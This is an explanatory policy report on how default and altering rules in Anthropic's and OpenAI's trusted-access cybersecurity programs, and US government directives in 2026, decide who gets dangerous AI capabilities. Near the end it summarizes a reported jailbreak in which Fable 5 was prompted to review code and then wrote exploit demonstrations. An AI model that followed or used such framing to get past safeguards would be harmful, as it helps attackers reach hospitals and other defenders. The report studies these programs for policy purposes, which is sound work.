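# How default rules decide who benefits from staged release of dangerous AI capabilities

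## Staged release, trusted access and default rules

Staged release means making an AI model or capability available to successive groups of users instead of to everyone at once. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI now apply it to hazardous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, through trusted-access programs, which give vetted users capabilities or reduced safeguards that other users do not get. Each program has a default rule that determines the outcome when no one acts to change it, so the default matters most for users whose access nobody ever decides on.

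A hospital security team that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on an enterprise plan can, for example, ask the generally available versions to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. If the team asks for help proving that a flaw in the hospital's own network is exploitable, Claude may block the request. To get past the block, the hospital has to apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026. An owner of the hospital's account has to submit the application, verify the organization, describe the team's work and attest to certain security controls. Anthropic then reviews the application. If Anthropic approves it, enterprise plans still require an administrator at the hospital to assign the access to the right staff before they can use it.

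If the owner never applies, the hospital goes without the restricted capability, even though no one at Anthropic has reviewed its case, found it untrustworthy or refused it access.

Real hospitals have been close to this position. Anthropic first limited its Claude Mythos model to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for firms that secure critical software. In *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, the technology chief of Baptist Health South Florida told Becker's Hospital Review that healthcare appeared to be missing from the partner list, and that thin margins and slow procurement make advanced security tools hard for hospitals to obtain. His counterpart at UNC Health hoped that software vendors would find the flaws and send out fixes quickly.

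### Why the same capability serves attack and defense

Defensive and offensive uses of the capability share most of their steps, so a developer cannot sell only the defensive half and has to vet users instead. Someone who wants to repair a program and someone who wants to break into it both start by finding a flaw, and both usually want to confirm that it is real. Their work differs only after that, when one writes a patch and the other an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a responsible repair or an attack. OpenAI also concedes there that restrictions meant to prevent harm have long caused friction for people working in good faith.

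Training does not separate the ability to exploit software from the ability to patch it. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, to exploit software. That ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

Even a finished patch helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic's researchers measured how much this helps by giving Mythos published fixes for the Firefox browser and the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and asking for working attacks. They chose flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff so it could not recall an answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the first proof of concept for a Windows flaw took 31 minutes. Mythos crashed the system with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws and built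 eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. A hospital cannot patch that quickly if its clinical systems have to stay up, and some of its older equipment will never receive a patch.

Earlier security tools have a mixed record on whether attackers or defenders gain in the end. Fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, helped attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but Anthropic points out that they are now a standard part of defense. The outcome has been worse for Cobalt Strike, which simulates network intrusions so that defenders can practice. Criminals have used it against hospitals and others since 2012. According to TechTarget, Health-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing threat information, made real headway against that abuse only in 2023, working with Microsoft and the tool's owner. Given this record, staged release is a bet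 that defenders will benefit from getting access first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a window in which defenders could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Defenders outside the program benefit only through the patches that insiders produce.

### From GPT-2 to vetted access

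Staged release began in February 2019 with a much weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-2, which generated coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI first released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study each size before releasing the next, and gave the public time to grow warier of what it read. Meanwhile, four research institutions worked with the model under negotiated agreements. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but minimal evidence of actual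 misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not see what well-resourced state groups were doing. Outsiders had also begun to replicate GPT-2, and one group published its version, so withholding the model offered less and less protection.

In 2019, people got GPT-2 after a nine-month delay even if they never applied for it. The largest difference in the trusted-access programs of 2026 is that they set no date for giving access to people who don't apply.

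A change in how developers deliver models made the newer arrangement possible. OpenAI released GPT-2 as files that anyone could copy, so it could not withdraw the model later. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for keeping the model on the developer's servers and letting users work with it there without giving them a copy. He wanted two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what; they can be built into the model or take the form of procedures such as vetting users. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. He thought publishing only some of the information would not work, because no amount of information would enable the good uses without also enabling harmful ones.

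Later in 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to release the model's weights (the parameters others need to run it) afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later, which ended the staged release.

Hosted access turns release into a series of decisions, because the developer can give different users different capabilities, change the terms and withdraw access. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list restricting access to vetted user groups among Google DeepMind's defenses against misuse, along with monitoring and training models to refuse. An outside body could do the vetting. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) contains an early proposal for a neutral "staged release board" to choose the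 first recipients, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. Shevlane also thought that developers could hand access decisions to others, or that governments could regulate those decisions. At present, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly vet applicants to their programs themselves.

### Promote, manage or deny

By 2025 the debate had moved from whether to restrict models to how much and for whom. *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses "differential access" to mean shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

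| Approach | Capability it suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, about the level of widely available open models | Everyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium risk and some higher risk | Vetted users in tiers; everyone else keeps a version with safeguards |
| Deny by default | The highest risk, such as giving a criminal group the abilities of a nation-state | A few selected defenders, under strict vetting and constant monitoring |

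The report proposes that developers use capability as a stand-in for real-world risk, which nobody can measure well. They would rate capability on a UK AI Security Institute scale that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's highest score in any area counts as its overall score, so a model that rates 2 in one area and 5 in another is treated as a 5. Developers would then assess each group of defenders on maturity, meaning its ability to use the tool securely, and on criticality, meaning how much depends on it. Hospitals tend to rate low on maturity and high on criticality. The report therefore favors software suppliers and security firms for the strictest approach, since their work protects many organizations downstream.

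The report warns that denying access carries its own risk, an "offensive overhang" in which attackers steal or build a capability that most defenders have never been able to use. Even under the strictest approach, it recommends that developers look for ways to give defenders an advantage.

The IAPS report calls the strictest approach "Deny by Default", but from here on this report uses the phrase more broadly. A program denies by default if users have no access until someone approves it, and grants by default if users have access until someone refuses or withdraws it. By this definition, managed access also denies by default, at least for the capabilities in its upper tiers. Managed access and the strictest approach differ in how many people can get access and how hard it is to get.

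### Defaults and the way out of them

The most developed vocabulary for this comes from contract law, much of which consists of terms that apply unless the parties choose others. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) divides the design of such a term into three questions: whether the parties may depart from it, what applies if they do not, and how they can depart from it. Scholars had studied the first two for decades. Ayres called the answer to the third the altering rule, which he defined as "the necessary and sufficient conditions for displacing a default legal treatment". In one of his examples, telemarketers may call an American household's landline unless the household asks them not to. Permission to call is the default, and the steps for joining the do-not-call list are the altering rule.

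In an example OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 blocks a user without special access who asks for a working exploit of a known web-software flaw. The reply applies the default rule by flagging the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk. It then directs the user to the Trusted Access for Cyber program to get authorization, which is the altering rule.

Sometimes there is no way out at all. Individuals can apply for the defensive tier of Anthropic's program, but only organizations can apply for the tier that covers penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weak points). For an independent researcher who wants that tier, denial is a mandatory rule, however much the program looks like one with an application form. Ayres also describes altering rules that lawmakers make burdensome on purpose, to keep most people in the default. An access program can have the same effect without anyone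 intending it, since a security requirement that stops impostors may also stop a short-staffed hospital. (A default can also serve to extract information from the party it disadvantages, in which case economists call it a penalty default.)

The analogy with contracts is limited because Ayres has in mind parties who can agree on terms other than the default. A hospital cannot negotiate with Anthropic over the form. Anthropic writes both the default and the altering rule, and decides whether the hospital has met that rule.

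Any default produces two kinds of error. Wrongful denial is withholding access from a user who would have used it for defense, whether that user is a hospital that Anthropic turned down or one that never applied. Wrongful access is giving access to a user who misuses it or lets it leak. Digital Health Insights noted that an unauthorized group has already claimed to have gained access to Mythos, though without malicious intent. This was wrongful access if an approved user let the group in. If the group broke in unaided, it was a security failure that stricter vetting would not have prevented.

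### Four ways for nothing to happen

An access program has at least four defaults, and they can conflict, though people often speak of "the default" as if there were only one.

If nobody at the hospital applies, it remains without access for as long as the program lasts. Subsidies alone do not change this. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for defenders with few resources, including health systems, but an eligible organization still has to apply. Anthropic's work with security vendors changes more. When a vendor builds Mythos into a product the hospital already runs, the hospital can receive suggested patches without applying to use the model itself, because the vendor has taken that step for it.

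On paper, a hospital can do nothing further while its application awaits review, even if the review is late. Anthropic aims to answer requests for the defensive tier within two days and requests for the penetration-testing tier within two weeks, and it acknowledges that the latter are running late because of high demand. A late application stays pending, and the applicant cannot edit or cancel it. An applicant whom Anthropic has refused, by contrast, may reapply after seven days with stronger evidence.

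A deadline has force only if it comes with a lapse rule, which sets what happens when time runs out without a decision. The application could be approved automatically, rejected automatically, or passed to another reviewer. Automatic approval would give the hospital access, which Anthropic could withdraw if that proved a mistake. Automatic rejection would at least let the hospital know where it stood and try again, though it sounds harsher than silence. Anthropic's published targets have no lapse rule, so the two-day figure is only a guide to what the hospital can expect, and the hospital is entitled to nothing if Anthropic misses it.

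Expiry rules set the default for users who already have access. If approval lasts until the developer withdraws it, users keep access without having to do anything. If approval expires unless they meet a new condition, they have to act to keep it. OpenAI set such a condition for individual members of Daybreak, its trusted-access program for cybersecurity, who had to meet new account-security requirements, including a physical security key, by October 1, 2026 to keep their access. A member who missed the notice could lose access without having done anything wrong. A single program can therefore deny access to applicants by default, grant it by default for a while once they are approved, and then deny it by default again.

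The main question in all four cases is who must act to change the outcome and who bears the loss if they do not. In the hospital's case, the account owner must act first, then Anthropic's reviewer, then the hospital's administrator, and a failure by any one of them leaves the team without the tool. Patients bear the worst of the loss. If attackers take the hospital's systems down for a long time, "people could die", Health-ISAC's chief security officer told Digital Health Insights. Granting access by default would move the burden of acting to Anthropic, which would have to spot the dangerous user and shut the account in time. If it failed, the loss would again fall mostly on outsiders, who could be patients of the same hospital.

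## How company access programs set their defaults

Anthropic and OpenAI each use several defaults in their cybersecurity programs. Both leave ordinary security work open to every user, block riskier work until someone approves it, and set further rules based on the model, the subscription plan and whether the work is for customers. Both companies changed these rules several times between July and December 2026, so the rules an applicant faces depend partly on the month.

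### What Anthropic leaves open and what it blocks

Besides the routine tasks in the hospital example, any user can use Claude for threat modeling and to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, as Anthropic noted when it revised the program in October. Anthropic's safety classifiers, automated filters that check for signs of hazardous use, may interrupt exploit validation, as in the hospital example, and malware analysis.

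An application can lift only some of the blocks. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sorted the blocked work into two categories. "High-risk dual use" included exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive security tools, and defenders could apply to have those blocks adjusted. A hospital analyst who wants to take a ransomware sample apart can therefore apply for help. "Prohibited use" included writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, and no application through the program could unblock it. The program's current rules keep this division. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose.

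Approved users still get some refusals on work their tier allows. Anthropic attributes these to false positives in the classifiers, which it continues to adjust.

### Three tiers and the proof each one requires

Before October 2026 the program had a single level of access, which covered only some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then split it into three tiers and added its Mythos models to all of them.

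Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and vulnerability validation, with no default limit on users per organization. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers authorized attacks on targets such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer infrastructure. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access. Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most such operators, and a hospital's security team would normally apply for that tier.

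For Defense Access, an organization verifies its identity with its legal name, address and registration number. It also attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the credentials that let software reach the model) at least every seven days. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

Red Team Access requires stricter controls, including background checks and organization-managed devices, as well as evidence that the applicant does offensive security work. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must supply a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, proof that at least two of its testers hold offensive-security certificates, and a redacted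 report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team must document its organization's security program, name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show evidence of its testers' skill.

An impostor would probably struggle to assemble that file, but so might a capable new firm, which has to assemble more of it than a famous firm does.

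If a hospital relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply instead of the hospital. Approval covers only internal work by default, so the firm needs a second approval to use its access on a client's systems. The hospital can speed up either application only by pressing its contractor.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test the systems in question and must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Its program pages do not specify which agency is involved or whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

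Anthropic has changed its response targets twice. In July it aimed to answer every application within two business days. In October it extended the target to seven business days and placed each applicant in the highest tier that the information supported. By early December applicants were choosing their own tier, and Anthropic had replaced the single target with its current targets for the two lower tiers, leaving Specialized Access without one.

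An organization that applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one now gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the request for the higher one. If the review stalls, the applicant still has Defense Access instead of facing the ordinary blocks, which is a considerably better default.

### Refusals and automatic transfers

In October Anthropic published five factors that could make an organization ineligible:

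- Its main business falls outside defense.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does.
- Its legal and regulatory environment creates a risk that others could divert the capability or compel it to hand over access.
- It primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which raises the risk that the capability is passed on or repurposed.
- It does not meet the requirements of the tier it applied for.

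An applicant can address some of these factors. Better documents may settle doubts about its identity, and it can install missing security controls. But if a company is in a country whose government could seize its access, a stronger application won't change that, so the right to reapply after seven days is of little use to it. By December, Anthropic had removed the list from the program's main help page without stating whether the factors still applied.

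Anthropic moved members of Project Glasswing into Specialized Access automatically and required no new approval for current models. Members of the old verification program kept their existing access on the same terms and moved to whichever new tier fitted them.

Organizations that did nothing in October 2026 therefore had very different levels of access. A Glasswing partner that ignored the announcement ended up in the top tier. A hospital that ignored it could still review its code but could not validate an exploit. Even with approval for internal use, a software company could not build a scanner on its new access and sell it, because Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products.

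There is a reasonable case for the transfer, since Anthropic had already selected the Glasswing partners and seen how they used the model. Making them reapply would have interrupted defensive work for little gain in safety. But the early members keep an advantage over later applicants, who have to show why Red Team Access is not enough for them and wait for a review with no target date. The exemption from reapproval covers only current models, so Anthropic could still ask more of Glasswing members when it releases its next model.

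Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw any customer's access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. The program requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption from retention.

### What changes when Anthropic approves someone

On Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, access turns on automatically after approval. On a Team plan, access covers every user, and the organization cannot limit it to the security staff. A small clinic on that plan would give its receptionist the same reduced safeguards as its security lead, although Anthropic advises against giving access to people who do not do security work.

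In enterprise organizations, by contrast, nobody has access until an administrator assigns it. Customers who use the API directly must assign access to a workspace, which stays inactive until it meets the security requirements. If an organization in either of the upper tiers exceeds its limit on workspace users, including administrators, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit.

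Eligibility also depends on the cloud provider. The program normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support. A hospital that gets Claude through Bedrock can therefore join only if it already has a data retention exemption.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI reorganized its Trusted Access for Cyber program into two tiers on August 10, 2026. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models that refuse fewer defensive requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity and covers penetration testing and exploit development. People in neither tier can use OpenAI's ordinary models for threat modeling, secure code review, patching and general defensive work.

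A user without approval faces both system-level filters that screen requests and the model's own trained tendency to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main general-purpose model at the time, but left the model's refusals in place. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to refuse less.

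OpenAI measured the difference with an internal set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue approval therefore barely changes the default for a team that needs to prove an attack works. The test covered the kind of work Red is meant for, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or checking patches.

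Blue has also failed to keep up with OpenAI's newer models. By the end of November, OpenAI applied the rules as follows:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization has Red | Reduced refusals |
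| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol returns to standard safeguards, even though no one has withdrawn the user's access to Blue. In November, OpenAI was working to give Blue users reduced refusals on Astra and advised them to choose GPT-6 Sol or Luna in the meantime.

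Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals in Red, but offers no way to apply for one. Any user in an organization can start its application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the remaining steps. The organization fills in an intake form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the contact named on the form with a request to verify the business. If nobody reads that email, the application goes no further. OpenAI also runs its own eligibility and suitability checks, decides which tiers the organization can have, and sends a welcome email once it has set up the access.

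OpenAI publishes broad criteria for access to Daybreak, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last criterion probably favors a software supplier over a hospital, which mostly protects itself and its patients. Officially, no contract or purchase guarantees access. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

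In its August change, OpenAI treated earlier members less generously than Anthropic later treated Glasswing members. Approval for Trusted Access, or for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber model, did not carry over to Red, so those members had to seek new approval. They could keep using GPT-5.5-Cyber, but OpenAI will remove it from the API on February 1, 2027, and customers who do nothing before then will lose their specialized model.

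After OpenAI grants approval, Daybreak stays off until an owner turns it on for particular users or projects, which have separate settings. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users who sign in with ChatGPT also have to turn on a toggle before making a request.

OpenAI reversed one of these settings for software that calls its models through the API. On earlier models, a request that did not name a Daybreak tier got the highest tier available to it. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards to such requests. This prevents reduced safeguards from applying to work that does not need them, but an approved security team that upgrades its model and forgets to name a tier in its requests will start seeing refusals again, even though it is still approved.

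### GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026, and Red membership alone does not include it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model that finds and validates exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers because it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

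The model's abilities explain the caution. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research setup. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's cyber capability Critical under its Preparedness Framework, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber's rating of High.

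An organization that wants GPT-6 Cyber must win approval for the Red tier and then for the model, and it must enforce single sign-on, which routes every login through one system it controls. For API access, it normally must also give OpenAI the internet addresses its requests will come from. If it does not want OpenAI to retain its data, it generally needs a further arrangement, Private Safety Processing. An owner then enables Red for a project. Each API request must name both the tier and the model, because selecting Red does not switch a user to GPT-6 Cyber.

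OpenAI also added checks on what people do once they have access. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something high-risk, and that the company monitors the model more closely for breaking rules.

OpenAI's help pages explain the technical setup in detail but give no criteria for choosing among Red customers and no way for a customer to check whether it is next. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI intends to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers, but at the end of November the model still required separate approval. If OpenAI carries out the plan, Red customers' existing approval will be enough to get the model, and their default will change from no access to access.

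### Security keys, and an error that sent users back to the start

OpenAI first gave individual Daybreak members until September 1 to register a physical security key, then extended the deadline to October 1. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because the credential must be impossible to copy off the device. Members must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by text message or email.

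The requirement protects against one form of wrongful access, an outsider taking over an approved defender's account. It can also exclude people who are willing to comply. Advanced Account Security is unavailable on company-managed accounts, so an employee cannot use one to qualify as an individual and depends on the employer to apply.

A user who loses access for not meeting the security requirements must fix the account and complete identity verification again, and even then OpenAI does not guarantee approval. A user who lost their only registered qualifying key could therefore lose access permanently.

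Some users lost access through no fault of their own. In the summer, OpenAI found a technical issue in its verification process, corrected it and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologized, calling the problem "our error", and told those users to reapply under its current eligibility requirements, but did not promise that they would regain access.

One user wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that they had lost Blue access after holding it for more than a month. They reapplied as instructed and got a message saying that either OpenAI could not verify their identity or the account was ineligible. Support confirmed that a technical issue had caused the original loss, but said it could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one.

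This is a single user's account, and the user may have failed a legitimate check the second time. OpenAI has not explained what went wrong. If the fault had let people through without proper verification, checking them again was sensible. OpenAI could still have left accounts active for a few weeks while it rechecked them, though some unverified people would have kept reduced safeguards during that time. Instead, it returned everyone affected to the default, so users had to verify again because of OpenAI's mistake and risked not getting their access back.

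Anthropic's Defense Access has a similar deadline. From December 15, 2026, it will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods, such as hardware keys, and will no longer accept API keys. In October Anthropic exempted earlier members' existing access, which stays under its old security terms. Newer members who use the API have to change how their software connects.

Membership can also affect how a user's data is used. OpenAI told Blue members in the autumn that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share data. After complaints, a safety lead at OpenAI told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data to prevent abuse. By that description, members cannot opt out of having their data used to prevent abuse.

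### Customer products and biology

Both programs exclude work for customers by default. In October Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services, in which a security firm's own staff use Claude and the customer sees finished results. By December it had opened applications for products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but only at the Defense level. It still accepts no applications for products that let customers prompt the model, so the default has no altering rule for those companies. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in any customer-facing product and sends companies that want to build one to a partner program, described in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*.

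Approval for cybersecurity work does not extend to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in force in every tier of the cyber program and vets life scientists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI also handles biology outside Daybreak, with controlled access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. A teaching hospital's security team could therefore have full approval while its virologists still had only default access.

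### The rules side by side

The table gives the cybersecurity rules as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Program | Default | Altering rule | Response time | Reasons given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Ordinary tasks open; dual-use tasks blocked | Verify identity, describe the work, attest to security controls | Two-day target | No commitment to give any | None listed; reapply after seven days |
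| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Closed | The same, plus stricter controls and proof of offensive work | Two-week target, running late | No commitment to give any | None listed; reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Closed; Glasswing members transferred automatically | Show authority to test critical systems; review involves the US government | No target | No commitment to give any | None listed; reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier |
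| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | Standard safeguards | Paid plan, physical security key, identity verification | No target | Support will not explain the checks | Support cannot override; another attempt only if OpenAI offers one |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue and Red for organizations | Standard safeguards; no cyber models | Intake form, business verification, OpenAI's decision, activation by an owner | No target | No commitment to give any | None listed; an account team can look into eligibility that seems wrong |
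| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | No access, even for Red members | Separate approval and extra security setup | No target | No criteria published | None listed |

Anthropic and OpenAI started with different rules for applicants who were turned down, but the rules have become similar. In July, Anthropic expected to occasionally decline eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. The program's later help pages mention only reapplying. In August, OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals after a failed verification, but by November it let some applicants try again.

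Reapplying is a weaker remedy than an appeal because the original decision stands without review, even if it was wrong, and the applicant has to make a better case. A hospital refused without explanation would first have to guess which part of its evidence was weak.

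## How the US government changed the default in 2026

In June 2026, even organizations that Anthropic had approved lost access to its strongest models, because the federal government had begun setting its own defaults. The government first asked developers to cooperate voluntarily, then issued a binding directive to Anthropic, and two weeks later asked OpenAI to restrict a launch. Each step changed what users got by default.

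| Date (2026) | Step | Result if nobody acted further |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Developers release models without federal approval |
| June 12 | Commerce directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | On paper, no access for foreign nationals; in practice, no access for anyone |
| June 26 | Commerce list of partners for Mythos 5 | Listed organizations get Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays off |
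| June 26 | Restricted preview of GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved companies get the model |
| July 1 | Access returns after Commerce lifts its controls | Fable 5 is open to the public again; Mythos 5 remains limited to partners |
| August 1 | Federal framework complete but unpublished | Outsiders cannot tell |

### An order that left release to developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities passed a certain threshold. The agencies would set that threshold through a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency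 would decide which models passed it. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

Under the order, the government's 30-day review comes before release to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. A hospital outside that group could therefore wait through both the review and the partners' head start. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, the administration's earlier plan had a mandatory 90-day review, which it cut to a voluntary 30-day one.

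The default was release, so a developer could ignore the framework and still release its model. Officials who wanted to stop a launch had to persuade the developer or find another law. The order had no rule for reviews unfinished after 30 days. Trump also specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

That disclaimer covers only the powers in its own section, and another clause preserves the legal authority agencies already had. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. Those actions contradict the order's spirit, but its wording did not stop the Commerce Department from requiring a license under a different statute.

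In the order, Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools and, "where appropriate", covered frontier models. But the order created no right enforceable in court, so a rural hospital that received no help could not use the order to sue for it.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

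Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license" until further notice to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreign nationals in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

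The directive did not bar Americans in the United States from using the models, but within hours Anthropic disabled both for all customers, saying it had to do so to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the restriction depended on users' nationality rather than their location. Anthropic had to deny access to a Canadian analyst at a Chicago hospital but not to an American colleague, though both might have used the same hospital account. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have checked some customers' passports, but the directive took effect immediately. Anthropic risked prosecution if it let a foreign national through, while shutting out every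 American would lose revenue and anger customers but break no rule in the letter. A company in that position has good reason to deny access to anyone whose nationality it cannot confirm.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) raises the possibility that the shutdown also served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the directive's consequences visible to every customer. But nobody has described a method that would have let Anthropic sort its users that evening.

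The directive had an altering rule, since Lutnick explained how to apply for a license, but it was less clear what Anthropic would have to show to get one. In a letter on June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him which criteria he would use to grant a license or lift the requirement, who would decide, and how long a decision would take (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

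### The reported jailbreak

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials said little in public, so the fullest version of their case comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account. Sacks described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or pull the model.

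Anthropic saw the finding as minor. Its June 12 statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, much like OpenAI's example of an ambiguous request. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

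Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose. But the tests are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them on the models that stayed on sale throughout. The government has published no competing results. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

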